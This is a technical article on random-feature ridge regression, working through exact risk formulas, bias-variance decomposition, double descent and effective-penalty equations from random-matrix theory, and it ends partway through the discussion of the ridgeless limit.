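# Random-feature ridge regression: exact risk, bias and variance in a solvable model of overparameterised learning

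## The model and the question it was built to answer

Random-feature ridge regression predicts a number from a list of inputs. It passes the inputs through a layer of random weights that stay fixed, then fits a linear formula to the layer's outputs. The method is mostly of theoretical interest, because mathematicians can calculate its error on new data exactly when the data set and model are large. That makes it a test case for studying why neural networks often predict well despite having more adjustable weights than training examples and fitting those examples perfectly.

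### Linear regression and the ridge penalty

Take n training samples, each a vector x of d inputs with a label y. Linear regression predicts y by a weighted sum θ·x and picks the weights that make the average squared error on the samples as small as possible. When d exceeds n, infinitely many choices of weights do equally well. When d is just below n there is a single best choice, but it tends to swing wildly in response to small errors in the labels. Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard proposed a remedy in 1970, ridge regression, which puts a price on large weights. Stack the inputs as the rows of an n × d matrix X and the labels in a vector y. Ridge regression minimises

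(1/n) ‖y − Xθ‖² + λ‖θ‖²

where λ, the ridge penalty, sets the price. Setting the derivative to zero leaves a linear system, and for any λ > 0 that system has exactly one solution:

θ̂ = (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy/n

The matrix XᵀX/n measures how much the training inputs vary in each direction. In a direction where they vary by s, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary least-squares coefficient by s/(s + λ). With λ = 0.1, the coefficient keeps 91% of its size when s = 1 and 9% when s = 0.01. Label noise causes most of its error in directions where the inputs barely vary, so shrinking the coefficients there helps, but ridge regression also shrinks some of the true signal.

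Letting λ go to zero gives the ridgeless limit. If there are more weights than samples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the limit is the one with the smallest norm. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) studies this solution. This solution matters for neural networks because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, reaches it even without a penalty on the norm, provided it starts from zero and takes very small steps (Mei and Montanari, 2020, *The generalization error of random features regression*).

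### The U-shaped curve and the second descent

Training error is the average squared error on the n samples used for fitting. Risk is the expected squared error on a new input, measured against the noiseless target. A user cares about the risk but can observe only the training error.

In the classical account, risk follows a U shape as the model grows. It first falls, because a model that is too small cannot express the pattern in the data, and then rises, because one that is too large also fits the noise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, lay out the theory behind the right-hand side of the U, which bounds the gap between training error and true error for every function in a class at once. These bounds loosen as the class gets richer, so the practical advice was to keep the class small or penalise complexity. Neural networks seemed to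 follow the same rule. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) describes experiments on networks from which Geman and colleagues concluded in 1992 that variance (roughly, how much the fit depends on chance) increases with width.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Without data augmentation or weight decay (a ridge penalty on the network's weights), it classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the same network again reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but 9.78% on the test set, which is about chance. The class of functions that training can reach is therefore rich enough to memorise random labels, so a bound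 that depends only on the richness of the class cannot explain the good result on real labels.

Sterkenburg and colleagues add an argument that makes the problem look worse. Suppose the labels are noisy, so that even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of cases. A classifier that fits its training data perfectly has zero training error and a true error of at least q. The gap between the two is therefore at least q, however much data there is, and any valid upper bound on the gap must be at least q too.

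Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, combined the U-shaped risk curve and the behaviour of large networks in a single picture. They fitted models of increasing size to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test risk followed the familiar U, then rose sharply to a peak where the number of features equalled the number of samples. At this size, called the interpolation threshold, the model could first fit the training data exactly, but the classifier was useless. Past the threshold the risk fell again, to below the bottom of the U. They called this shape double descent and saw a similar one in a trained network with one hidden layer and in random forests.

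Physicists had found the peak by around 1990. According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), Vallet and colleagues found it in experiments in 1989, and Opper and colleagues derived it in a special case in 1990. These physicists mostly varied the number of samples rather than the size of the model.

The peak is not specific to neural networks. In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) samples the smooth function tanh(10x) at 51 evenly spaced points and fits polynomials of increasing degree. At degree 50, where the polynomial first passes through all the points, the largest error exceeds ten million. The error drops sharply within a few more degrees, although the final fit is still not close.

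Risk peaks where the model first fits the training data exactly because only one solution fits at that size, however large its weights. If another feature is added, the old solution is still available with zero weight on the new feature, so the smallest norm that fits the data cannot increase. Belkin and colleagues used this to explain the second descent, arguing that larger models contain smoother exact fits, on the assumption that smoothness suits real data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that theorems connect the simplicity of a whole class of functions to a small generalisation gap, but no theorem similarly connects the simplicity of an individual fitted function to low risk.

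Researchers also disagree about what the horizontal axis should measure. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) questioned the use of raw parameter counts to measure complexity. The curves for several of the simpler methods become U-shaped when plotted against the paper's preferred measure, an effective number of parameters. The paper did not address deep networks.

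A model with a calculable risk is useful here because the calculation replaces the appeal to simplicity. The calculation gives the height of the peak and the depth of the second descent, and shows which assumptions about the data they depend on.

### The model

The modeller first draws a p × d matrix W with independent entries of mean zero and variance 1/d, and leaves it alone from then on. For each input x, the product Wx is a list of p numbers, the random features. In the nonlinear version a fixed function φ, such as max(0, ·), acts on each of the p numbers separately. The last step is ridge regression with the features in place of the inputs. If Z is the n × p matrix whose rows are the features of the training samples, the fitted output weights, or readout, are

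β̂ = (ZᵀZ/n + λI)⁻¹ Zᵀy/n

and the prediction at a new input is β̂·φ(Wx). Even with a nonlinear φ the prediction is linear in the weights that training can change, which is why a closed formula survives.

Random features were introduced to machine learning to save computing time. A kernel measures the similarity between two inputs, and a kernel method predicts from a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and every training input. Such methods can approximate almost any function given enough data, but they need an n × n table of similarities between the n training inputs, which becomes unmanageable for large n. In 2007, Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* proposed approximating the kernel with randomly drawn features. For the Gaussian kernel, each draw is a random frequency vector ω, which gives an input x the two features cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x).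 Multiplying the cosines of two inputs x and x′, multiplying their sines, and adding the two products gives cos(ω·(x − x′)), whose average over ω is exactly the kernel. A few hundred draws come close to this average, so ordinary ridge regression on the features approximates the kernel method without the n × n table.

On a census data set of 32,000 people, sinusoidal features with 500 random frequencies reached 14.9% error in 9 seconds, while an exact kernel machine took 7 minutes to reach 15.1%. On a forest-cover data set of 522,000 samples, the sinusoidal features had 11.6% error, against 2.2% for the exact method. Another kind of random feature matched the 2.2% in 25 minutes, while the exact method took 44 hours.

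The saving exists only when p is far below n. Belkin and colleagues think the second descent went unnoticed partly because nobody therefore had a reason to use more random features than samples.

The same formula describes a two-layer neural network whose first layer is frozen at its random starting values, and this interpretation is older. *Distributed Supervised Learning using Neural Networks* (2016) traces it to the original perceptron, which had a fixed first layer of binary projections. In 1992 Schmidt and colleagues analysed networks with random hidden weights, and Pao and Takefuji proposed the "random vector functional link" network; *LoRanPAC* (2024) lists both alongside the later "extreme learning machine". Freezing the layer replaces a hard optimisation problem with a linear system, but the features cannot adapt to the data.

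### Why study the linear version?

Without φ, the prediction β·(Wx) equals (Wᵀβ)·x, which is a linear function of the inputs, so the second layer seems to add nothing. If p is at least d, the model can express every linear function. If p is smaller, it can express only those whose weight vector is a linear combination of the p rows of W.

The extra layer lets model size vary separately from the number of inputs. Ordinary linear regression has one weight per input, so the only way to add parameters is to add inputs, which changes the task. Mei and Montanari list this among the shortcomings of linear regression as a model of double descent, since it mixes the effect of extra parameters with the effect of a higher input dimension. Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, similarly objects that most of the linear-regression analysis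 by Hastie and colleagues compares different problems, and so does not lead to a double descent curve. With W, n, d and the target can stay fixed while p increases from 1. Bach simulates 200 samples with 400 inputs each and finds the full double descent curve, with a U shape below p = 200, a peak at p = 200, and a second descent beyond it.

With linear features, the threshold at p = n exists only if d is at least n. This is because an exact fit to noisy labels needs a feature matrix of rank n, and the rank of XWᵀ cannot exceed the smallest of n, d and p. Bach's example satisfies this condition, with d twice n. A suitable nonlinear φ removes the need for d ≥ n.

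Bach's inputs also vary more in some directions than in others, and the first descent may depend on that. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, solve a related model in which no direction is special. There are D unknown coefficients with total squared size 1, and the analyst observes n of their D Fourier values. The fit uses p randomly chosen coefficients and sets the rest to zero. With n = D/4 and no noise, their formula gives a squared error of 1 for p near zero. The error grows without bound as p approaches n, then falls to 0.75 at p = D. No model with p below n has a lower error than predicting zero, so the first descent is missing, but the peak and the second descent still occur.

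### Bias and variance

Imagine fitting the model many times over, with fresh random ingredients each time, and averaging the predictions at an input x. Call a single fitted predictor f̂, the average predictor f̄ and the noiseless target f*. Then

E(f̂(x) − f*(x))² = (f̄(x) − f*(x))² + E(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²

The decomposition follows from writing f̂ − f* as (f̂ − f̄) + (f̄ − f*) and squaring. The cross term averages to zero because f̂ − f̄ does. After also averaging over new inputs x, (f̂ − f*)² gives the risk, (f̄ − f*)² gives the bias (strictly, the squared bias), and (f̂ − f̄)² gives the variance. For example, if the target is 1 and the fitted predictor gives 0.6 half the time and 1.0 the other half, the average prediction is 0.8. Bias and variance are then 0.04 each, and the risk is 0.08.

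The identity holds for any choice of "fresh random ingredients", but the choice differs between papers. Mei and Montanari average over the label noise alone, while Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, average over the training inputs, the label noise and W. An error that counts as bias in one paper can therefore count as variance in the other.

### Notation and scale

Labels follow y = θ·x + σε, where ε is random noise of variance 1, so the label noise has variance σ². A nonlinear target can replace θ·x. The inputs have unit variance and ‖θ‖² = 1, so when the inputs are uncorrelated, predicting zero for every input gives a risk of exactly 1. A model with risk above 1 then does worse than always predicting zero. First-layer entries of variance 1/d give each linear feature a variance of about 1. Published formulas need some conversion to match these conventions.

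| Quantity | Symbol or value | Lin and Dobriban | Mei and Montanari |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training samples | n | n | n |
| Input dimensions | d | d | d |
| Random features | p | p | N |
| Weight on the squared readout norm | λ | λ | λN/d |
| Variance of the label noise | σ² | σ² | τ² |
| Signal strength | 1 | α² | F₁² (linear part) |
| First layer | independent entries, variance 1/d | orthonormal rows, so p ≤ d | random rows of length 1 |

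The penalty is the entry most likely to cause mistakes. When p is much larger than d, WᵀW is close to (p/d) times the identity. A given linear function then needs a readout with squared norm only about d/p times that of θ, so a fixed λ acts like an ordinary ridge penalty of λd/p and weakens as features are added. Mei and Montanari's factor N/d cancels this effect. Rahimi and Recht add the penalty to the sum of squared errors instead of the average, which makes their λ larger by a factor of n.

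## Bias and variance when samples far outnumber inputs

The model is easiest to solve when the training set is so large that a fresh one would give almost the same fit. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) solved this case for linear features in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*. In experiments on trained networks, including ResNets, they found that bias fell steadily as width increased, while variance rose and then fell. Their theorem shows the same pattern in a model whose first layer is random and never trained.

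The theorem assumes Gaussian first-layer weights W, noiseless labels and isotropic inputs, meaning inputs with identity covariance. The ratio n/d grows without bound while p/d stays fixed at g. The average predictor is averaged over both the training data and W.

### How the data matrix drops out

With noiseless labels, y = Xθ, and the features of the training samples are Z = XWᵀ. Putting both into the ridge formula gives the readout

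β̂ = (W(XᵀX/n)Wᵀ + λI)⁻¹ W(XᵀX/n)θ

The data appear only through XᵀX/n, the covariance of the training inputs. Its true value is the identity, and for large n and d its eigenvalues lie between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))². With 100 samples per input that range is 0.81 to 1.21, and with 10,000 it is 0.98 to 1.02. In the limit XᵀX/n is simply I, and the prediction at a new input x becomes x·Mθ, where

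M = Wᵀ(WWᵀ + λI)⁻¹W

So the fitted function is linear with weight vector Mθ, its risk is ‖θ − Mθ‖², and nothing in it is random except W.

Label noise would also average out, so leaving it out changes the result little. For p = d/2, ten samples per input and no penalty, the formulas in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) give a risk of 0.526 + 0.053σ². The risk tends to 0.5 as the number of samples grows, so the limit can be a good approximation even at this ratio.

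### Without a penalty, the fit is a random projection

When p < d and λ tends to zero, M approaches the orthogonal projection onto the span of the rows of W, which is a random p-dimensional subspace. In this limit, the fit keeps the part of θ inside the subspace and loses the rest.

Rotating the rows of a Gaussian W gives another W that is just as likely, so the average of M has no preferred direction and must be a multiple of the identity. M is a projection onto p dimensions, so its trace is p and the multiple is p/d = g. The average fitted weight vector is therefore gθ, and since ‖θ‖² = 1, the squared bias is (1 − g)².

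For the risk, note that I − M is also a projection and so equals its own square. The average of ‖θ − Mθ‖² is then the average of θᵀ(I − M)θ, which is 1 − g. Subtracting the squared bias leaves the variance:

(1 − g) − (1 − g)² = g(1 − g)

The variance is zero at g = 0, rises to 1/4 at p = d/2, and returns to zero at p = d. Once p reaches d, the subspace is the whole space, so the fit is perfect for any W. With unlimited data, these values are exact even when d is small. For example, projecting a unit vector in the plane onto a random line through the origin (d = 2, p = 1) gives a risk of 0.5, split into 0.25 squared bias and 0.25 variance.

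When p = d/2 and d is large, this variance comes from the component of the projected vector Mθ at right angles to θ. Mθ has squared length of about 1/2. Its component along θ has length 1/2, which contributes 1/4 to the squared length. The other 1/4 comes from the component at right angles, which puts weight on combinations of inputs unrelated to the target. The direction of this component depends on W, so averaging over many draws of W removes it and leaves θ/2.

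Averaging the predictions of K networks, each with its own W, divides the variance by K. With two networks of p = d/2 features each, the averaged prediction has a risk of 0.25 (bias) + 0.125 (variance) = 0.375. But the two networks use d features in total, and a single network with d features would make no error.

### The formulas for any penalty

With λ above zero, look at the eigenvalues s of the d × d matrix WᵀW. Along each eigenvector, M keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of θ and misses λ/(s + λ). The eigenvectors point in random directions, so on average θ has an equal share along each of them. Three quantities then come out of the one missed fraction:

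- its mean over the d eigenvalues, b, is the square root of the squared bias
- the mean of its square is the risk
- its statistical variance over the eigenvalues is the variance of the predictor

This also explains the peak at p/d = 1/2. As λ goes to zero, the missed fraction is 0 for p of the directions and 1 for the other d − p. It behaves like the flip of a biased coin, which is least predictable when both sides are equally likely, at p = d/2. Lin and Dobriban find the same value of p/d in a related calculation with fewer samples, and write that its role does not seem straightforward to understand. The coin comparison explains it at least when data is ample.

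To go further one needs the distribution of the eigenvalues. It settles to a fixed shape as d grows, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Yang and colleagues prove their result by computing moments of Wishart matrices, which are matrices of the form WᵀW with Gaussian W. The mean missed fraction b turns out to be the positive root of a quadratic,

b² + (λ + g − 1)b − λ = 0

and the self-consistent equation in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* reduces to the same quadratic when samples are unlimited. The risk needs no further random-matrix theory. The square of λ/(s + λ) equals λ/(s + λ) minus λ times its derivative in λ, so the risk is b − λ(db/dλ). Solving the quadratic and differentiating gives

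S = √((λ + 1)² + 2(λ − 1)g + g²)

squared bias = ((S − λ − g + 1)/2)²

risk = (1 − g)/2 + (λ(g + 1) + (g − 1)²)/(2S)

and the variance is the difference between the last two.

The preprint by Yang and colleagues has a separate risk formula for g below 1. At g = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, that formula gives 0.512, but direct calculation gives 0.517. The single formula above gives 0.517 and holds for g both below and above 1. After rescaling, it follows from the second moment that Lin and Dobriban state for the Marchenko–Pastur distribution.

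Here are the values at λ = 0.1, rounded separately, next to the risk without a penalty.

| p/d | Squared bias | Variance | Risk | Risk as λ → 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.606 | 0.148 | 0.754 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.188 | 0.517 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.156 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0 |

In the rows with p below d, the penalty hardly changes the risk but shifts some of it from variance to bias. At p = d/2 the squared bias rises from 0.25 to 0.330 and the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.188. With unlimited noiseless data, the unpenalised fit already minimises the risk for the given W, and a small change in λ near a minimum has almost no effect on the total. Any reduction in variance is therefore offset by a nearly equal increase in squared bias.

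The row p = d looks worse, with a risk of 0.156, whereas the unpenalised fit has zero risk. W is square in this case, and about a fifth of the eigenvalues of WᵀW are below 0.1. A penalty of 0.1 removes more than half of the signal in the corresponding directions. At p = 2d the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.17, so the fit keeps 63% of the signal even in the worst direction, and an average of 92% across directions.

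### How the penalty moves the variance peak

For small λ and g below 1, expanding the formulas gives

variance ≈ g(1 − g) − 2λg

which is largest at g = 1/2 − λ. The shift comes from the uneven way the penalty treats the p directions that the model can represent. On average it takes away a fraction λ/(1 − g) of the signal in each of them. This loss grows as p approaches d, because the small eigenvalues multiply, so the penalty cuts the variance more on the right of the hump than on the left.

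The approximation is accurate only for quite small penalties. At λ = 0.01 the exact maximum is at g = 0.492, close to the predicted 0.49. At λ = 0.1 it is at 0.478, well above the predicted 0.4, and by λ = 1 it has moved above one half, to about 0.73.

Lin and Dobriban use an orthonormal first layer, so WWᵀ is the identity and the penalty shrinks every representable direction equally. With ample data, their variance formula reduces to g(1 − g)/(1 + λ)². As λ grows, the hump gets lower but its peak stays at p = d/2. The unequal eigenvalues of a Gaussian W therefore cause the peak to move, but they are not needed to produce the hump.

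### Why the risk has no peak

Adding a feature adds a row w to W, which adds the matrix wwᵀ to WᵀW and cannot lower any eigenvalue. Every missed fraction λ/(s + λ) therefore shrinks or stays the same, and so does its square. For any fixed λ, both the bias and the risk therefore fall steadily as the model grows. The variance need not fall steadily, because it measures how unequal the missed fractions are, and they are most unequal at intermediate model sizes.

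Yang and colleagues argue that the shape of a risk curve depends on the relative size of bias and variance, with double descent as one special case. In their theorem, the fall in squared bias always outweighs any rise in variance. Without a penalty and for p below d, a small increase in g changes the squared bias at a rate of −2(1 − g) and the variance at a rate of 1 − 2g. These rates add up to −1 at every g, so the risk falls linearly. If the variance were more than twice as large, the risk would rise at first. An experimenter who tried only models with p below d/2 would see falling bias and rising variance, as the classical account predicts, and would have no sign that the variance starts to fall above d/2.

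Without a penalty, the readout's squared norm diverges at p = d, where W is square and close to singular. With noiseless labels, this is also the size at which the model first fits all n samples exactly. For p below d, the squared norm is g/(1 − g), which is 1 at g = 0.5, 9 at g = 0.9 and 99 at g = 0.99. Beyond p = d it falls again, as 1/(g − 1).

The predictions remain stable throughout because W transforms the training inputs and the new inputs in the same way, as Rocks and Mehta (2022) explain in *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features*. W shrinks some combinations of inputs almost to zero, so the readout needs very large weights to recover them. W also shrinks the same combinations in a new input, so the large weights multiply tiny numbers and the product comes out right. The risk peak at p = n comes instead from small eigenvalues caused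 by having few samples, and the model never gets near it when n is far above d.

### Is it really variance?

The hump appears only if randomness in the choice of W counts towards the variance. Rocks and Mehta object to counting it. They hold W fixed, average the predictor over training sets alone, and then average the squared bias over W. They regard this as the textbook definition and list the papers by Yang and colleagues and by Lin and Dobriban among those that depart from it. In the limit of ample data, a given W produces the same fit from every training set, so under Rocks and Mehta's definition the variance is zero and the whole risk of 1 − g is bias.

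They object that the other definitions mix up the limits of the architecture with the effects of random sampling, and that papers using them have reached conflicting conclusions about whether the bias diverges at the interpolation threshold. Lin and Dobriban defend the wider definition, arguing that random initialisation is routine in modern machine learning. Averaging over W also lets them calculate how much an ensemble of networks would gain, which they could not get directly from a decomposition with W held fixed.

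Whether variance rises and then falls with width depends on how variance is defined. In this theorem, variance measures how much two networks with different random first layers disagree, and its rise and fall do not involve overfitting the training data.

### When some input directions vary more than others

The symmetry argument for the average of M fails if the inputs have a general covariance matrix Σ. Dereziński, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Precise expressions for random projections*, worked out what replaces it. Their interest was in compressing large data matrices, but the projection they study is the same one. With ample data and no penalty, the fit projects the vector Σ^(1/2)θ onto the span of the rows of WΣ^(1/2). In a direction where the inputs have variance s, the average projection keeps a fraction of about

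s/(s + κ)

where κ is the number that makes these fractions add up to p over all d directions. The relative error of the approximation is of order 1/√r, where r is the trace of Σ divided by its largest eigenvalue, provided that p stays below r by a fixed factor. For isotropic inputs every s is 1, so κ = d/p − 1, and the fraction is p/d as before.

Ridge regression on the raw inputs, with unlimited data and a penalty of κ, would keep exactly these fractions. So the random first layer shrinks the average fit as a ridge penalty would, even though λ is zero. Dereziński and colleagues call this implicit regularisation.

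Suppose half of the input directions have variance 1.9, the other half have variance 0.1, and p = d/2. Then κ is about 0.44, and the average fit keeps 81% of the signal in the high-variance directions and 19% in the low-variance ones. If θ is spread evenly over all directions, predicting zero has a risk of 1, as it does for isotropic inputs, but the model's risk is 0.22 instead of 0.5. The squared bias is 0.07 instead of 0.25, and the variance is 0.15 instead of 0.25.

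## How the random matrices reduce to one effective penalty

With unlimited data, the covariance XᵀX/n of the training inputs equals its true value, and only the first layer W is random. When n is comparable to d, XᵀX/n stays far from its true value however large n and d are, so the formulas must account for its randomness too. By a result from random-matrix theory, one can replace the random matrix in the ridge formulas with the true covariance if one also replaces the penalty λ with a larger one. Doing this twice, once for the data and once for the features, solves the model.

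### How far the sample eigenvalues spread

Take plain ridge regression on d inputs first, with no random layer. Write Σ for the true covariance of the inputs and Σ̂ = XᵀX/n for the sample covariance. If the inputs are isotropic, every eigenvalue of Σ is 1, but those of Σ̂ follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, as the eigenvalues of WᵀW did in the last section. As n and d grow with the ratio q = d/n held fixed, the density of the nonzero eigenvalues s approaches

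√((s₊ − s)(s − s₋)) / (2πqs), where s₊ = (1 + √q)² and s₋ = (1 − √q)²

If d exceeds n, a further d − n eigenvalues are exactly zero, because n samples cannot span d directions.

The eigenvalues run from 0.09 to 2.91 with two samples per input, and from 0 to 4 with one. With half a sample per input (d = 2n), half the eigenvalues are zero and the rest lie between 0.17 and 5.83. Collecting more data does not narrow the range if d grows at the same rate.

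### Replacing the matrix by a larger penalty

Ridge regression depends on these eigenvalues through the matrix R = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, called the resolvent. With noiseless labels, the fitted weight vector is Σ̂Rθ. The replacement rule is

Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ ≃ Σ(Σ + κ₁I)⁻¹

for a suitable κ₁ > λ. Nothing on the right is random, so the right-hand side is a deterministic equivalent of the left.

In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026), M ≃ M̄ means that the trace of A(M − M̄) tends to zero for every fixed matrix A whose squared entries have a bounded sum. For example, uᵀMv approaches uᵀM̄v for any two unit vectors u and v chosen before seeing the data. The matrices can still be very different. For isotropic inputs with d = 2n, as λ goes to zero, the left-hand side becomes the projection P onto the span of the training inputs, and the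 right-hand side becomes I/2. The eigenvalues of P are all 0 or 1, while those of I/2 are all 1/2, but uᵀPu is still close to 1/2 for almost every data set.

Deterministic equivalents therefore cannot be multiplied. P is a projection, so P² = P ≃ I/2, whereas the square of I/2 is I/4. The rule gives the average fit directly because the fit involves one resolvent, but the risk is quadratic in the fit, so it involves two and needs a separate calculation. Researchers use "two-point" equivalents for such products, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses one for a pair of resolvents with different penalties.

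### Finding κ₁ by leaving out one sample

The following is a sketch of the standard argument, which Bach gives in more detail. Remove sample i from Σ̂ without changing the factor 1/n, and let R₋ᵢ be the resolvent without it. Putting the sample back adds xᵢxᵢᵀ/n to Σ̂. The usual formula for the inverse after such a rank-one change gives

Rxᵢ = R₋ᵢxᵢ / (1 + cᵢ), where cᵢ = xᵢᵀR₋ᵢxᵢ/n

The vector xᵢ is independent of R₋ᵢ, so cᵢ is a sum of many small random terms and is close to its mean, tr(ΣR₋ᵢ)/n. Removing one sample hardly changes that trace, so every cᵢ is close to the same number, c = tr(ΣR)/n.

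Now multiply both sides by xᵢᵀ on the right and average over the samples. The left-hand side becomes RΣ̂, which equals I − λR exactly. On the right, independence allows us to replace xᵢxᵢᵀ by its mean Σ, which leaves RΣ/(1 + c). So

I − λR ≃ RΣ/(1 + c)

and solving for R gives λR ≃ κ₁(Σ + κ₁I)⁻¹ with κ₁ = λ(1 + c). Subtracting both sides from I gives the replacement rule.

It remains to find c. Putting the new expression for R into c = tr(ΣR)/n gives c = (1 + c) · (1/n) tr Σ(Σ + κ₁I)⁻¹. Solve this for 1 + c, and the result is an equation for κ₁ alone:

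λ = κ₁(1 − (1/n) tr Σ(Σ + κ₁I)⁻¹)

Statisticians call the trace in this equation the degrees of freedom, df₁. An input direction with variance s adds s/(s + κ₁) to it, which is close to 1 if s is far above κ₁ and close to 0 if s is far below. So df₁ is roughly the number of directions that the fit captures. The equation then becomes λ/κ₁ = 1 − df₁/n, where df₁/n is the degrees of freedom per sample. The larger this ratio is, the further κ₁ rises above λ. Bach calls the difference between κ₁ and λ "self-induced" regularisation, because it comes from the sampling rather than from the user's choice of λ.

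### A penalty that survives when λ vanishes

For isotropic inputs, df₁ = d/(1 + κ₁), and the equation becomes a quadratic:

λ(1 + κ₁) = κ₁(1 + κ₁ − d/n)

Its positive root takes these values:

| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ → 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d = n/2 | 0.174 | 0.020 | 0 |
| d = n | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0 |
| d = 2n | 1.184 | 1.020 | 1 |

As λ goes to 0, κ₁ is about 2λ when d = n/2, and it shrinks much more slowly, like √λ, when d = n. When d = 2n, it tends to 1, because n samples cannot determine more than n directions and so df₁ cannot exceed n. With d = 2n and no penalty, df₁ = n, and d/(1 + κ₁) = n gives κ₁ = d/n − 1 = 1. The minimum-norm fit then keeps half of θ on average, as ridge regression with unlimited data and a penalty of 1 would.

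### From the average fit to the risk

The average fitted weight vector is Σ(Σ + κ₁I)⁻¹θ, where the average is over the training inputs and the label noise. Write

B = κ₁² θᵀΣ(Σ + κ₁I)⁻²θ and γ = (1/n) tr Σ²(Σ + κ₁I)⁻²

The trace in γ is a second version of the degrees of freedom, df₂, which squares each direction's contribution and so is never larger than df₁. The limiting values are

squared bias = B

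variance = γ(B + σ²)/(1 − γ)

risk = (B + γσ²)/(1 − γ)

Bach averages over the label noise only, and therefore counts all of B/(1 − γ) as bias.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from a feedback. The formulas above can be rearranged as

variance = γ × (risk + σ²)

where risk + σ² is the mean squared error on a new noisy label. Adding a sample to the training set moves the fit in proportion to the error that the fit would otherwise have made on it. If those errors are large, the fit depends heavily on which samples happened to be drawn. This scatter then adds to the errors, which add to the scatter, and so on. The total is the series 1 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − γ).

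Differentiating the equation for κ₁ shows that the same factor is the slope dκ₁/dλ. When d = n, κ₁ behaves like √λ near λ = 0, where its slope is infinite. So as λ tends to 0, γ tends to 1 and the variance diverges. With λ = 0.01, γ is 0.82 and label noise adds 4.5σ² to the risk.

When d = 2n and there is no penalty, B = 1/4 and γ = 1/2, so the risk is 1/2 + σ². The noiseless part, 1/2, matches the previous section's result for a random projection onto half the dimensions.

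In the example from the last section, half of the input directions have variance 1.9, half have variance 0.1, and θ is evenly spread. With n = d/2 samples, no penalty and no noise, setting df₁ = n gives κ₁ = 0.44. Then B = 0.07, γ = 0.70 and the risk is 0.22. The κ, squared bias and risk are the same as for d/2 random features with unlimited data, because limited data and limited features each confine the fit to a random subspace of d/2 dimensions.

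Bach compares all this with the textbook "fixed design" setting, where the test inputs are the training inputs themselves with fresh noise. There the risk is

λ² θᵀΣ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻²θ + (σ²/n) tr Σ̂²(Σ̂ + λI)⁻²

Replacing Σ̂ by Σ and λ by κ₁, then dividing by 1 − γ, gives the risk on new inputs. With a well-chosen penalty, df₂ is usually far below n, so γ is small and the division makes little difference.

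### Adding the random layer

Now put W back and hold it fixed for the moment. The readout is a ridge regression on p features whose covariance is WΣWᵀ, so the result for plain ridge regression applies with this matrix in place of Σ. (For Gaussian inputs, the part of the target that the features cannot express is independent of them and acts as extra label noise.) This gives

λ = κ₁(1 − df₁/n)

where df₁ is now the trace of WΣWᵀ(WΣWᵀ + κ₁I)⁻¹ and still depends on W.

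To remove W, note that WΣWᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as Σ^(1/2)WᵀWΣ^(1/2). The rows of W are p independent random vectors, so this second matrix is p/d times a sample covariance built from p "samples" with true covariance Σ. The leave-one-out argument works again, with rows of W in the role of data points and κ₁d/p in the role of the penalty. Let

*I* = (1/d) tr Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹

be the degrees of freedom per input, in italics to distinguish it from the identity matrix. The second replacement gives df₁ = d*I* and κ₁ = κ(p/d − *I*), and the two steps together give

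λ = κ(p/d − *I*)(1 − (d/n)*I*)

*New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob, 2026) states the equation in this form. Its solution κ is the effective penalty. The model, averaged over the data, the noise and W, keeps a fraction s/(s + κ) of the signal in a direction of variance s.

To see what each factor does, divide by p/d:

λd/p = κ(1 − df₁/p)(1 − df₁/n)

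The left-hand side is λ converted to an ordinary ridge penalty, as in the first section. The factor 1 − df₁/n accounts for finite data, and 1 − df₁/p accounts for finite features. These factors are the unused shares of the samples and features, and κ rises as either share shrinks. If n is infinite, the data factor is 1, and for isotropic inputs the equation becomes the quadratic for b in the last section, with b = κ/(1 + κ).

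With isotropic inputs and finite n, *I* = 1/(1 + κ). Multiplying through by (1 + κ)² leaves a cubic in κ:

λ(1 + κ)² = κ((p/d)(1 + κ) − 1)(1 + κ − d/n)

The correct κ is the largest root of the cubic, which is the only root that makes both brackets positive. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob describe it as the unique positive solution, but when n and p are both below d, the two brackets can both be negative, and the cubic can have three positive roots. With p = n = d/2 and λ = 0.01, for instance, two roots are below 1 and one is above.

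The ridgeless limit does not require solving a cubic. If λ tends to zero, one of the three factors on the right of the fixed-point equation must vanish:

- If d is the smallest of the three numbers, κ goes to zero and *I* to 1.
- If p is the smallest, *I* tends to p/d. The features run out first, κ stays positive and κ₁ goes to zero.
- If n is the smallest, *I* tends to n/d. The data run out first, and κ and κ₁ both stay positive.

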